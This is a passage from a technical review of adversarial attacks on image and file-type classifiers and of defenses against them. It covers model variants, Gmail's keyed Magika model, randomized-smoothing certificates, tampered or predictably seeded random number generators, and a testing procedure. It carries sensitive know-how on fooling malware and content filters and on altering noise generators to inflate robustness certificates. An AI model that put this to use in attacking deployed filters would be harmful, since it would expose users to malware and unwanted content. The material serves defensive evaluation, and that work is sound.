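The car's computer makes and uses its variants as follows:

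1. It copies the factory network and adds a random number to every weight. For a table of weights M, each number is uniform between w × min(M) and w × max(M), where w sets the strength of the change.
2. It retrains the copy on the stored training data until accuracy on a separate set of photos has stopped rising for five passes through the data.
3. It repeats this until it has a set of networks, usually 20.
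4. For each road sign, it runs the networks and takes the most common answer.
5. If the networks disagree too much, it treats the sign as a possible attack and can ask the driver.

Training from a changed copy of the factory network is faster than training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, it took 11 passes through the data at w = 0.1, compared with 44 from scratch.

Song and colleagues built adversarial examples that all fooled the factory network, then tested them on a new network trained from scratch. Only 6.72% fooled the new network on handwritten digits, 17.3% on CIFAR-10 and 7.17% on traffic signs. When 20 retrained copies voted, they correctly classified up to 98% of the adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They did worse on digits, where the attack had made larger changes, although 20 networks trained from scratch correctly classified close to 100% of those examples.

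Voting helps because the networks that an example fools tend to give different wrong answers, not the one the attacker wanted. In a test with 20 new networks, all 20 gave the same answer for 49% of the adversarial examples, and 99.5% of those examples had fooled none of the networks.

The alarm for disagreement flagged more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos at its strictest setting, where any disagreement counts. On traffic signs, a setting that flagged 4% of unaltered signs stopped nearly all attacks, but that result assumes that the driver classifies every flagged sign correctly, which is a lot to expect at highway speed.

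Retraining 20 traffic-sign networks took about 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer with a 512-core graphics chip and 16 GB of memory, running at 30 watts. An electric car could do this while charging overnight. Running all 20 networks for every sign would be slow, even in parallel, which was only 1.25 to 1.45 times faster than running them one after another. The car can therefore start with three networks and add more only if they disagree. It used 3.08 or 8.37 networks on average, depending on how much agreement it required, and took about 20% or 50% of the time needed to run all 20 in parallel. With the 4% alarm rate, this lowered the share of attacks stopped by about 2 percentage points.

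This method would be harder to use on phones. The networks in the experiment classify photos of 32 × 32 pixels, and a network for full-size photos would take far longer to retrain. Every device also has to store the training data, so a filter like SafetyCore would have to put a collection of explicit pictures on every phone, which no company would do.

The experiments also don't test the attacker that Song and colleagues describe. That attacker has the training data and knows the procedure, so they can make 20 or 200 variants on their own computer and look for a sticker that fools most of them. The tests used only examples built on the factory network, with changes just large enough to fool it. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, larger changes carried over to the new network more often. The 98% is therefore a good estimate for a careless attacker but only an upper limit for a careful one.

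### Gmail's file-type model

Nasr and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker does train more variants. They studied Magika, an open-source Google model that identifies a file's type from 1,536 of its bytes. Gmail uses it to send each attachment to the right malware scanner, so a mislabeled file may go to a scanner that isn't designed for it. The public release had the same weights as Gmail's version, so an attacker could download an exact copy of the production model. With Gmail's permission, the researchers got a malicious PDF past its checks and into a second account of their own.

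They then asked how much it would help if Gmail ran a different variant from the public one. The test set had 1,130 files, ten for each type that Magika recognizes. With 10 bytes changed, attacks succeeded 90% of the time against the exact model, but only 35% of the time against a model retrained with another seed. (The paper gives other counts for 90% success: 5 bytes if the file doesn't have to stay valid, and 13 if it does.)

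The 35% is higher than most results for image networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, trained ten copies of a network for each of two photo collections and tried three attacks on every pair of copies. Between 5.4% and 27.0% of the examples that fooled one copy also fooled the other. But their attacks, like the one Song and colleagues used, look for the smallest change that fools the copy being attacked. This change moves a photo only just past the boundary where that copy's answer flips, and the boundary is slightly different in other copies. An attacker who wants an example to fool other copies too can push the photo further past that boundary.

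Success against the unseen target rose from 35% toward the level of a direct attack when the attacker trained several substitute models with different seeds and built examples that fooled all of them at once. Adding even one substitute made a clear difference. The researchers trained the substitutes without Google's training data, using about 20 million files they had collected from public sources.

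Nasr and colleagues also tried larger differences between the public and the production model:

- **A different network structure.** Attacks carried over less often, but success rose again when the attacker trained substitutes with a variety of structures.
- **Secret positions for the bytes the model reads.** This cut success sharply against an attacker with one substitute. With up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from randomly chosen positions, success went above 90%. An attacker who could also send test files to the production model to narrow down the positions needed fewer substitutes.
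- **Adversarial training of the production model.** This helped against small changes, but accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of 10 bytes, and below 90% at 15 bytes. Once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, attacks succeeded nearly every time.

The researchers concluded that standard defenses such as randomization didn't reduce the attack's success by much. They had in mind an attacker with plenty of computing power. A new seed does help against an attacker who has the compute to train only one substitute model, but a developer can't count on that limit, because training a small model like Magika a few more times takes little compute and an attacker has to do it only once.

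### The keyed model that Gmail deployed

Gmail now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, and Google trains the model on files scrambled with the same key. The scrambling is a single round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. With full encryption, a tiny change to a file would completely change the model's input, and accuracy dropped significantly as the researchers added rounds. They also scrambled each 16-byte block separately, because linking the blocks together hurt accuracy.

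In a test, the attacker trained 512 substitutes, each with its own key and seed, and built examples that fooled all of them. With 50 bytes changed, these examples fooled the target only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not be due to the attack, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

The key probably works better than a new seed because networks trained with different seeds still read the same bytes and so learn similar patterns. With different keys, the same change to a file changes each network's input differently. This difference matters more than the number of possible keys. The secret byte positions also had many possible settings, but the settings were similar enough for an attacker to cover them by sampling.

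The production model is a deterministic variant that exists only on Google's servers, and its protection depends on the key staying there. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker could still fool it with full access to the model or by sending it a very large number of files. They also don't claim to stop examples built on unrelated models.

The same defense would be much weaker in a phone app, where an attacker can usually extract the key along with the weights. If every phone has the same key, the attacker then has an exact copy of the target. Giving each phone its own key means training a separate network for each one. Scrambling may also reduce accuracy more on photos than when identifying file types. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works for Magika because different file types have very different byte patterns, and they don't know whether it would work where the patterns are subtler.

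### Phone models that expose the server's

Many companies run a large model on a server and ship a smaller version in an app. They often make the smaller version by compressing the large model, either by storing each weight with less precision (quantization) or by deleting weights that matter little (pruning). The two models then have different weights, but they tend to share weaknesses because one is derived from the other.

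Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured the effect on 19 networks. In their attack, the attacker uses the small model to approximate the large model's gradient, and so needs fewer queries to the server. This made the large models up to 100 times more vulnerable, and the risk increased with the similarity between the two models.

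They proposed reducing the similarity on purpose before releasing the phone's model, a method they call similarity unpairing. It continues training the phone's model with the loss

L = (classification error) + λ × (similarity of the two models' gradients),

where λ sets how much the similarity counts. The phone's model stays accurate while its gradients turn away from the server's. Hong and colleagues report that this reduced how often attacks carried over by up to 90%. Their abstract also says that it reduced the number of queries an attack requires by a factor of 10 to 100. Taken literally, that would help the attacker, so they presumably mean that the attacker needs 10 to 100 times more.

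Nasr and colleagues tried the method on Magika, with ten passes of extra training and little loss of accuracy. It helped against an attacker who used the released model as it was. But an attacker who knew about the defense could apply the same extra training to make more substitute models, and then needed to change far fewer bytes to reach a 90% success rate.

For a company that runs a model on both phones and a server, unpairing is still worth doing. It requires only one extra round of training, doesn't change the server's model, and prevents the easiest attack. It doesn't help if attackers have already extracted the phone's model. The company would then have to retrain the server's model away from the leaked one.

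### How many variants a fleet can support

A company could also give every phone its own variant. Zhang and colleagues measured the training time and storage this requires for a mid-sized image network, using one high-end graphics card. Each extra copy took about 3,800 seconds to train and 78 MB to store. At that rate, training copies for 10,000 phones would take 440 days on one card. Copies for a million phones would take 120 years on one card, or about six weeks on 1,000 cards, and would need 78 TB of storage. The company would also have to deliver a different file to every phone.

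Zhang and colleagues therefore developed cheaper variants, which all contain the same trained network. Each copy adds a second set of scores to the network's own:

M_i(x) = M(x) + R_i(x), rescaled so that the scores add up to 1,

where M is the shared network and R_i is different for each buyer. In their best version, R_i compares the photo with secret patterns, which take up 2 KB and add 0.4 milliseconds to each answer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.3% to 94.5%. Only 2.5% to 9.2% of attacks on one copy worked on another, compared with 5.5% to 27.0% for separately trained copies.

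Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can use their copy but can't read its weights, for example because protected hardware hides them. An attacker who extracts the weights breaks this assumption and can delete R_i and attack M, which every phone shares. The scores R_i adds rarely change the answer on unaltered photos, or accuracy would have fallen further. They would therefore probably rarely change it on a photo that makes M confidently wrong.

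For another of their designs, a short calculation shows that this kind of attack must work. It needs no extra storage, because R_i is just M's own scores in a shuffled order, multiplied by 0.8 for CIFAR-10. Suppose an altered photo makes M give a wrong class a probability of p. That class scores at least p in every copy. A competing class can score at most 1 − p from its own probability, plus 0.8p if the shuffle pairs it with the wrong class. The wrong class therefore wins whenever

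p > (1 − p) + 0.8p, or p > 83%.

If the shared network assigns a photo to a wrong class with more than 83% confidence, that photo fools every copy, regardless of the shuffle. An attacker who has the weights can build such a photo without knowing anyone else's copy.

Variants therefore need separate training to be useful against extracted weights, but a company doesn't need a different variant for each phone. Suppose it trains K variants and spreads them evenly over 10,000 phones. An attacker extracts one variant and builds a photo that fools it. The photo works on every phone with the same variant and on a share t of the rest.

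| Number of variants | Phones fooled if t = 6% | Phones fooled if t = 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,540 | 4,150 |
| 100 | 694 | 3,565 |
| 10,000 | 601 | 3,501 |

Going from one variant to ten helps a lot, but going from 100 to 10,000 makes almost no difference. Past 100 variants, only a lower t helps much. A company with money for 100 training runs might therefore do better with ten variants that differ more from each other.

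Making variants differ on purpose also takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues note that methods for training networks to have different weak spots compare every network with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of networks. The two papers they cite stopped at two and six networks.

A small pool also lets an attacker collect every variant. If each phone gets one of ten variants at random, an attacker has to extract the model from about 29 phones on average to see all ten. They can then look for a photo that fools all ten, testing it against every variant the company ships.

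Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who had the full weights of several copies and kept only the examples that fooled all of them. As the attacker got more copies, these examples fooled an unseen copy more often, in what they describe as a gradual rise, and the benefit of adding secret patterns to separately trained networks shrank roughly linearly. Their attacker had only copies that buyers had received, but Magika shows that an attacker can train the missing copies.

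Variants also complicate testing and updates. The ten separately trained CIFAR-10 copies had an average accuracy of 96.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If accuracy follows a bell curve, about 230 of 10,000 phones would get a network more than 2.6 points worse than average, so the company has to check every variant before shipping it. Testing a variant on 10,000 photos takes only about 35 seconds. Finding out why one customer's phone misclassified a photo is harder, because engineers first have to get that customer's variant.

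With each update, the company can train the old variants a little further or start again with new ones. Further training takes less compute, but an attacker who extracted the old variant then has a model closely related to the new one. New variants require a full set of training runs. Either way, anyone who saves the old versions from their own phone gains another substitute model with each release.

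### When the victim's own variant leaks

Using different versions of the model gives no protection once the attacker has the victim's version. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes reconstructed networks that differed from the originals only by rounding errors. Every adversarial example built on a reconstruction also fooled the original.

Song and colleagues argue that extracting a car's own networks would require physical access. Malware or an unprotected backup might be enough to extract a phone's version of the model, and someone targeting one person may have a chance to handle the phone. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping that version in protected storage and out of backups.

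If the company trains the variants, it can test them all, but a leak of its files exposes every customer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller can delete the random seeds once the copies exist, but a company that wants to investigate complaints or repair a variant has to keep something that identifies it. If each device trains its own, as in Song and colleagues' design, there is no central collection to steal, but the company can't check a device's networks before they go into use, so the device has to do that itself.

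Zhang and colleagues also suggest, without testing the idea, that variants could help trace an attack. An adversarial example built on a copy with secret patterns would carry signs of those patterns, which the seller could compare with its records to find the buyer. An attacker could avoid this by removing the patterns or by building the example on substitute models they trained themselves, which are not in the seller's records.

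If the victim's variant leaks, the company has to train a new one and the phone has to download it, whereas a phone can replace a leaked noise key by generating a new one. The attacker can also keep the old variant as one more substitute. If the phone also adds fresh noise to each photo, a stranger with the leaked variant still has to average over that noise until the replacement arrives.

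## Robustness certificates and the random number generator behind them

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on a model's true robustness. Randomized smoothing provides a certificate that gives a lower limit, and the certificate's proof still holds if an attacker copies the weights. But the certificate no longer protects a device if the attacker learns the noise before choosing an input, or if someone has tampered with the software that generates the noise.

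### From noisy copies to a certified radius

As before, f is the network, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and g is the smoothed classifier, the ideal vote over all possible noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues certify an answer as follows:

1. The developer trains the network on noisy photos, since a network that has seen only clean ones often misreads noisy copies.
2. The software runs the network on a few noisy copies of the photo (100 in their tests) and takes the most common answer, A, as its guess.
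3. It runs the network on many new noisy copies (100,000 in their tests) and counts how many it assigns to A.
4. From this count it calculates p, a lower limit on the true probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to A. The limit is too high in at most a share α of runs, which they set to 0.1%.
5. If p is above 50%, the software returns A with a certified radius R. Otherwise it abstains.

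The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is an upper limit on the probability of any other class. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. The software sets q = 1 − p, which simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no change to the photo with a Euclidean length below 1.16 can alter g's answer.

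A change of length 1.16 is small when spread over a whole photo. Cohen and colleagues note that a length of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps. Spread over all 150,528 color values of an ImageNet photo, a length of 1.16 allows less than one step per value, and on a CIFAR-10 photo it allows about five. The attacks on DiffPure could change every value by 4 steps on ImageNet and 8 on CIFAR-10, so a certificate of this size wouldn't rule them out.

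### Why the proof survives a leak of the weights

The proof considers the worst network that could exist. Suppose an attacker changes the photo by an amount of length d. The noisy copies now scatter around a new center, and the network may get more of them wrong. The worst network has all its mistakes on the side toward which the attacker moved the photo. Cohen and colleagues show that this network still assigns a share

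Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

of the noisy copies to class A, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this gives:

| Length of the attacker's change | Noisy copies still in class A, worst network |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.1 | 55% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.3 | 39% |

Class A keeps its majority for any change smaller than 1.16, whatever the network. Cohen and colleagues' theorem "assumes nothing about f", and the weights affect the formula only through p. An attacker who has copied the weights can find the most damaging change for the real network, but it can't do more harm than a change of the same size would do to the worst network with the same p.

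Real networks usually withstand changes larger than the certified radius. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, cite an attack that Cohen and colleagues ran with full access to the weights. It found adversarial examples for 17% of certified ImageNet photos within 1.5 times the radius, and for 53% within twice the radius. Maho and colleagues found that attackers who could only send queries needed changes at least 30 times the certified radius. A developer who expects the weights to leak should plan with the figures from Cohen and colleagues.

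The weights do help an attacker choose a target. At a radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier had a correct, certified answer for 37% of photos, and there was no useful guarantee at that radius for the other 63%. Anyone with the network can run the certification procedure to find out which photos those are. They can also use a certificate to skip the region where no adversarial example exists. Dahiya and colleagues describe an attack that skipped this region and found adversarial examples more often than earlier methods.

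A large radius also doesn't mean that the answer is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes altered photos that receive a certificate with a large radius for a wrong class. The attack moves a photo so far into the wrong class that the network gives the same wrong answer for nearly every noisy copy. A large radius is therefore not evidence that a photo is unaltered.

### The vote that a device can take

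The certificate describes g, not the limited vote that a phone or server takes, and the two answers can differ.

The change of length 1.1 in the table lies inside the certified radius. The worst network still classifies 55% of noisy copies correctly, so g gives the right answer, but a simple majority vote over 101 copies would be wrong about 16% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prevent most of these mistakes by having the software abstain unless the top class leads the runner-up by more than chance would explain. With 100 copies, two competing classes and α = 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes. For the change of length 1.1, the software would return the wrong class roughly once in 100,000 runs. But it would abstain about 99% of the time, so an attacker can force it to abstain without leaving the certified radius.

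The developer has to decide what the app does when the software abstains. A nudity filter should blur the picture, because showing it would give the attacker what they wanted. An age check could ask for another form of proof. Honest users will run into abstentions too. On unaltered ImageNet photos, the software abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

A small vote also supports only a small certificate, because the lower limit p has to allow for luck. Suppose the network assigns exactly 99% of the noisy copies to one class, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%:

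| Noisy copies counted | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.11 |
| No limit | 1.16 |

Even a unanimous vote over 100 copies of a photo certifies a radius of only 0.75, so a phone that uses 100 copies can't certify a radius of 1.16 for its user's photo. The developer may have certified test photos with 100,000 copies each, but those certificates apply only to the test photos.

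### What changes when the attacker knows every draw

The limit α on wrong answers assumes that the noise is independent of the photo. If the attacker chooses a photo before the noise is drawn, at most 0.1% of possible sets of draws produce a wrong answer for it. But any particular set can still produce wrong answers on some photos, and an attacker who knows the set can search for them.

If the software uses the same 100 draws every time, its answer is the most common class among

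f(x′ + r₁), f(x′ + r₂), …, f(x′ + r₁₀₀).

Once the attacker knows all 100 draws, the model is an ordinary deterministic classifier. In a simple majority vote, the attacker needs to fool it on only 51 of the 100 copies, or 67 if the software can abstain, even if the same photo would not fool it under most other sets of draws. Lucas and colleagues conclude that when an attacker knows the fixed seed, a certificate "can no longer be justified".

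*Distributional Adversarial Loss* showed that a large enough set of fixed draws can be nearly as robust as fresh noise, but the set may have to be very large. Suppose an attacker may change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photo by up to 8 steps in either direction, which allows 17^3072 altered photos, and that none of them fools the network on more than 25% of all possible draws. By a standard bound on random sums, the chance that n random draws give a wrong majority on one altered photo is at most e^(−n/8). Adding this bound over all the photos gives a small total only if n exceeds 8 × 3,072 × ln 17, or about 70,000. This calculation is very conservative, so fewer draws might be enough in practice, but it gives no guarantee for a set of 100.

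Lucas and colleagues found that with about five or more noisy copies, fixing the noise made almost no difference to robust accuracy, even though the attacker knew the noise. This is good evidence that most of smoothing's measured robustness comes from voting over nearby points rather than from hiding the noise. Knowing the exact draws adds little, probably because a change that fools the network under one draw often fools it under the others too.

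The experiment by Lucas and colleagues doesn't prove that the certificate still holds. They used one standard gradient attack on one dataset of small photos, and a failed attack doesn't show that no adversarial example exists. They describe the conflict between theory and measurement as unresolved and leave the effect of knowing a fixed seed to future work. A developer whose noise might leak can therefore still cite the measured robust accuracy, with the usual caution about stronger attacks, but shouldn't advertise a certified radius.

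Testers can also make the opposite mistake and declare a certificate broken too soon. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) discusses an attack on certificates that exploits rounding. The concern is reasonable, because the proof assumes noise that can take any real value, while computers store rounded numbers. But the paper objects that the attack seems to count a single wrong majority vote as a success, and that vote could be wrong by chance. To show that the smoothed classifier g itself is wrong, a tester has to find clearly more votes for the wrong class than for the right one. The tester should also count these votes on new draws of noise, because a search through many photos will eventually find a wrong majority by chance.

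### Changing the noise to inflate a certificate

The certificate is wrong if the noise doesn't follow the bell curve, even if nobody can predict the noise. Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who can't change the model but can change its random number generator, for example by planting altered code in a software library. The US National Security Agency set a precedent for such an attack by promoting a generator with a hidden weakness. That generator became the default in a widely used encryption library.

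Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default generator in NumPy, a common Python library for numerical work. PCG64 produces random 64-bit numbers, and NumPy turns each one into a Gaussian value. One bit sets the sign, eight bits select a slice of the bell curve, and the remaining bits set the position within the slice. Changing the sign bit so that negative values become positive badly distorts the noise.

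Noise that is always positive mostly brightens the photo. It also varies less from copy to copy, with a standard deviation of about 0.6σ instead of σ. The noisy copies then look more alike, the network gives them the same label more often, and p rises. The formula still multiplies by the full σ, so the certified radius comes out too large.

Dahiya and colleagues ran their tests on 500 CIFAR-10 photos, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per certificate, and compared each radius with the one from an unaltered generator. They also ran the standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, on 1,000 streams of a million bits each. A good generator should pass each test on at least 980 streams.

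| Alteration | Largest overstatement of the radius | Photos with a radius overstated by more than 1.5 times | Streams that passed the frequency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes every negative value positive | 81 times | 28% | 0 |
| Makes some negative values positive | 18 times | 9% | 299 |
| Moves many values toward zero | 41 times | 26% | 0 |
| Moves some values toward zero | 6 times | 7% | 309 |

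According to the paper's abstract, the attack produces an overstatement of up to 81 times and NIST's tests fail to detect it, but these results come from different settings. The alteration that produced the 81-fold overstatement failed the frequency test on every stream. The two subtler alterations passed only on streams of up to about 100,000 bits. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for the frequency test, so a developer could follow the guidelines and still miss these two.

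The figure of 81 also exaggerates the practical effect. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.80. A radius that grew 81 times must therefore have started below 0.01, which is almost no certified protection. The share of photos whose radius is overstated by more than 1.5 times is more useful to a developer. For the subtler alterations, that share is 7% to 9%, still enough to make a certificate unreliable.

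A simple accuracy check can catch the strongest alteration, which produces the same noise as taking the absolute value of ordinary Gaussian noise. When Dahiya and colleagues tested this noise directly, the number of correct answers fell from 374 to 314 out of 500. They call the loss nominal, but a developer who reruns the same test photos after every software update would notice it.

Tests on the finished Gaussian values work better than tests on the raw bits because they measure the property the certificate needs. Dahiya and colleagues applied a standard normality test to 5,000 values from each generator that altered the sign or moved values toward zero. The test detected every alteration except the subtlest shift toward zero. No single normality test reliably caught every alteration, and the unaltered PCG64 failed one of the tests at 100,000 values. Dahiya and colleagues recommend running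 several tests, with a sample of about 100,000 values for uses that depend on Gaussian noise.

### Weak seeds and generators in common frameworks

A generator can produce perfect Gaussian noise that an attacker can predict. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how 13 machine-learning frameworks and libraries choose their seeds and generators. Their default seeds include:

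- **A fixed string.** Keras uses the text "global_seed" unless the developer sets something else.
- **A number from a limited range.** The version of Keras built into TensorFlow picks a seed between 1 and a billion, few enough for an attacker to try them all.
- **The time.** PyTorch falls back on the system clock on 32-bit Windows, and one of TensorFlow's privacy tools uses it by default for some of its noise.
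- **Whatever the developer supplies.** JAX has no default seed, so its security depends on the developer's choice.

The other common source is the operating system's random data, which comes from unpredictable events such as electrical noise and the timing of keystrokes. TensorFlow, NumPy and, on most systems, PyTorch use it.

A fixed default seed is as bad as one that the developer writes into the app. A seed based on the clock narrows the attacker's search. Prabhu and colleagues calculate that if an attacker knows a program's start time to within ten seconds, and the clock counts microseconds, there are only ten million possible seeds. The attacker can test each one on their own computer if they have an answer from the target to compare it with. A clock that counts only whole seconds would be worse, because a sender could build a photo for the 60 draws that the phone might use in the next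 minute.

A strong seed doesn't make a weak generator secure. Nobody can feasibly predict the output of a cryptographically secure generator, even after seeing some of it. Only two of the 13 products, both privacy libraries, offer such a generator, and one of them leaves it off by default because it is slower. PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on CPUs, and an attacker who sees enough of its raw output can work out its internal state and calculate all later output.

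Dahiya and colleagues describe PCG64 as cryptographically secure because it passes NIST's statistical tests. Prabhu and colleagues say that none of NumPy's generators is cryptographically secure, and they are right to distinguish security from passing statistical tests. These tests detect bias and patterns, and a predictable generator can pass them.

The study covers tools for developing and training models, not the software that runs finished models on phones. Prabhu and colleagues also focus mainly on training and privacy, where a predictable seed can expose people's data. A phone app that adds noise may get its random numbers from the app's programming language or the operating system. The developer has to check what the shipped app uses, because the settings in the training code don't show this.

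### RNGGuard and its cost

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, a tool that finds and replaces unsafe random functions in a framework. It first scans the framework's source code for functions that generate random numbers and for everything that depends on them. When a program starts, RNGGuard swaps the unsafe functions in memory for its own versions. Developers don't have to edit the framework, but they do have to load RNGGuard before it.

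It has two modes. The static mode enforces fixed rules. In PyTorch, for example, it supplies a generator seeded by the operating system whenever the program doesn't specify one, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. The dynamic mode also tests the random numbers as the program uses them. It compares samples of 100 values with the expected distribution and warns the developer if they differ too much.

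| Mode | Time to draw 1,000 Gaussian values | Time for one pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without RNGGuard | 0.016 ms | 15 s |
| Static | 0.024 ms | 22 s |
| Dynamic | 1.581 ms | 132 s |

The static mode made each random function call take 46% to 112% longer, depending on the function. It added 16.5% to the total time of training with privacy noise, where other steps take longer. Prabhu and colleagues sped up the dynamic mode by running the tests alongside the training and checking only every tenth sequence of random numbers. Private training then took 108 seconds per pass, compared with 55 seconds without RNGGuard.

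The timing tests did not cover smoothing. In the static mode, most of the extra time goes into creating a new generator for each call, about 0.008 milliseconds for Gaussian noise. An app that draws noise 100 times per answer would therefore take less than a millisecond longer on the test machine, far less than the time needed to run the network 100 times.

The static rules work well for weak seeds, but they leave two gaps for a randomized classifier. The rule that requires a cryptographically secure generator covers privacy noise, so a developer would have to extend it to smoothing. A fresh seed also doesn't help if someone has altered the generator's compiled code, as Dahiya and colleagues did.

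The dynamic mode is meant to catch wrong distributions. It detected a modified function that returned uniform values instead of Gaussian ones, which is a large difference. Prabhu and colleagues didn't test this mode on Dahiya and colleagues' altered generators. One of those passed a normality test on 5,000 values, so a test on 100 values would probably miss it too.

### Requirements for the noise source

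These requirements apply to a victim's phone or a server, not to a device that the attacker controls.

The seed must be secret and unpredictable. The software should take at least 128 bits from the operating system's secure generator, and never build a seed from the time, a device number or a constant. It should also use a system function that waits until the generator is ready. Prabhu and colleagues cite cases in which researchers recovered encryption keys from devices that had generated them just after startup, before the system had collected enough unpredictable events. The seed must also stay out of logs, crash reports and backups.

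The generator should be cryptographically secure, which matters most on a server, where attackers can collect many answers. This adds little running time when a network run takes far longer than drawing its noise.

**The software should change seeds regularly without giving the attacker new draws for old photos.** Prabhu and colleagues recommend frequent reseeding, which limits how much an attacker learns from one leaked seed. If the software uses fresh noise, it can take a new seed for each photo. If it fixes the noise for each input with a secret key, one leaked seed exposes the noise for only one photo. The key should change after a suspected leak rather than on a schedule, because a new key gives the attacker new draws for all their old photos.

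A secret key also preserves the limit on wrong answers. The noise for a photo looks as random as fresh noise to anyone without the key, so the attacker can't choose a photo to suit the noise. If the key leaks, the limit no longer applies.

The developer should test the distribution of the Gaussian values that the shipped app adds to photos, on the kind of chip the app runs on, because errors can enter when the software converts raw bits into noise. Running several tests on 100,000 values before each release is more practical than testing on users' phones. A single failure may be chance, so the developer should repeat the test with new seeds before blaming the generator. Certifying a fixed set of photos with both the app's generator and a second, independently written one, then comparing the radii, also helps. The altered generators that Dahiya and colleagues built would have stood out in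 this comparison.

**The library must come from a trusted source.** Statistical tests can miss a small alteration, so the developer should also verify that nobody has changed the code. Prabhu and colleagues point to tools such as Sigstore, which check digital signatures on software packages. The check should cover both the generator and the code that turns its random bits into Gaussian noise, and the developer should repeat it whenever either is updated. A server operator who rents computers also relies on the cloud provider's random numbers and should include the provider in the review.

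## Testing a randomized defense against each attacker

An attacker who knows the noise can fool a randomized model far more often than one who has to guess it, so one robust accuracy figure can't cover both. A developer can get the figures they need from six tests, run in this order:

1. **Unaltered photos.** Measure accuracy without an attack, averaged over many draws.
2. **Noise removed.** Switch the noise off, attack the model and confirm that the attack succeeds.
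3. **Known draw.** Fix the noise, reveal it to the attack and score the altered photos with the same noise.
4. **Hidden draw.** Build the attack by averaging over 1, 10 and 100 draws, and score it on new ones. Keep adding draws until robust accuracy stops falling.
5. **Repeated attempts.** Send each altered photo as many times as a real attacker could.
6. **Unseen variant.** If devices or servers run different weights, attack a version that the attacker doesn't have.

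An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack has a bug. Hidden noise can't cause a failure in the early tests, so bugs are easier to find.

| Case | Tests that give the relevant figure |
|---|---|
| The owner wants a different answer on their own device | Noise removed or known draw, whichever gives lower accuracy |
| A distant party relies on an answer from the attacker's device | The same two, unless protected hardware hides the noise. Then hidden draw and repeated attempts |
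| The target is a victim's device | Hidden draw, plus repeated attempts if resending brings new noise, and unseen variant if phones differ |
| The target is a server | Hidden draw and repeated attempts, plus unseen variant if the server's weights differ from the leaked ones |

None of these tests covers an owner who simply replaces the model's answer.

### Checking the attack before the defense

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends starting with the randomness disabled by holding the noise at a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken, and the tester should fix it before going further. Once it succeeds, the tester gradually restores the randomness and checks that the success rate begins to fall.

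A tester can restore the noise gradually by running it at 10%, 25%, 50% and then 100% of its normal strength. If robust accuracy jumps from near zero to 60% at the 10% setting, the tester should suspect a problem with the attack, since so little noise rarely gives that much protection.

Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to state what the attacker knows about the randomness. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because some ineffective defenses would pass every item on it.

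Fixing the noise at one value differs from removing it, so a tester should do both where possible. Some purifiers don't work properly without noise, though, and for those the tester has to check the attack with the noise fixed at a known value.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing: a single large step works better than many small ones, random changes fool the model where the gradient attack doesn't, or a larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues add an extreme case in which the attack may change every color value by up to half the full range. It can then turn any photo solid gray, so no model can do better than guessing. If a model with ten equally common classes still scores 40% at that setting, the attack isn't working.

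These checks are harder to interpret for a network that is robust even without noise, because even a correct attack will fail on many photos. A unit test solves this by building a model with known weak spots. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every test photo has a nearby altered version with a different class. An attack that misses one of these versions is too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) applies this test to the attack that the defense's developers had used, and the attack passed only 60% of the time. The defense's randomness caused huge spikes in the loss, which made the gradient misleading. The loss was smooth without the randomness, and averaging over the randomness was enough to break the defense.

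### Fixing the draw

For the known-draw test, the tester has to fix every random number the model uses, including any from a second generator. The tester can catch leftover noise by sending one photo 100 times and checking that the scores are identical. One fixed draw may be unusually easy or hard to attack, so the tester should repeat the test with several seeds and report the average. To represent an owner who chooses the draw, the tester can instead keep the seed that works best for the attack on each photo.

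An attacker who knows the draw should never do worse than one who doesn't. If robust accuracy is higher with a known draw than with a hidden one, the known-draw attack needs repair.

### Averaging until accuracy stops falling

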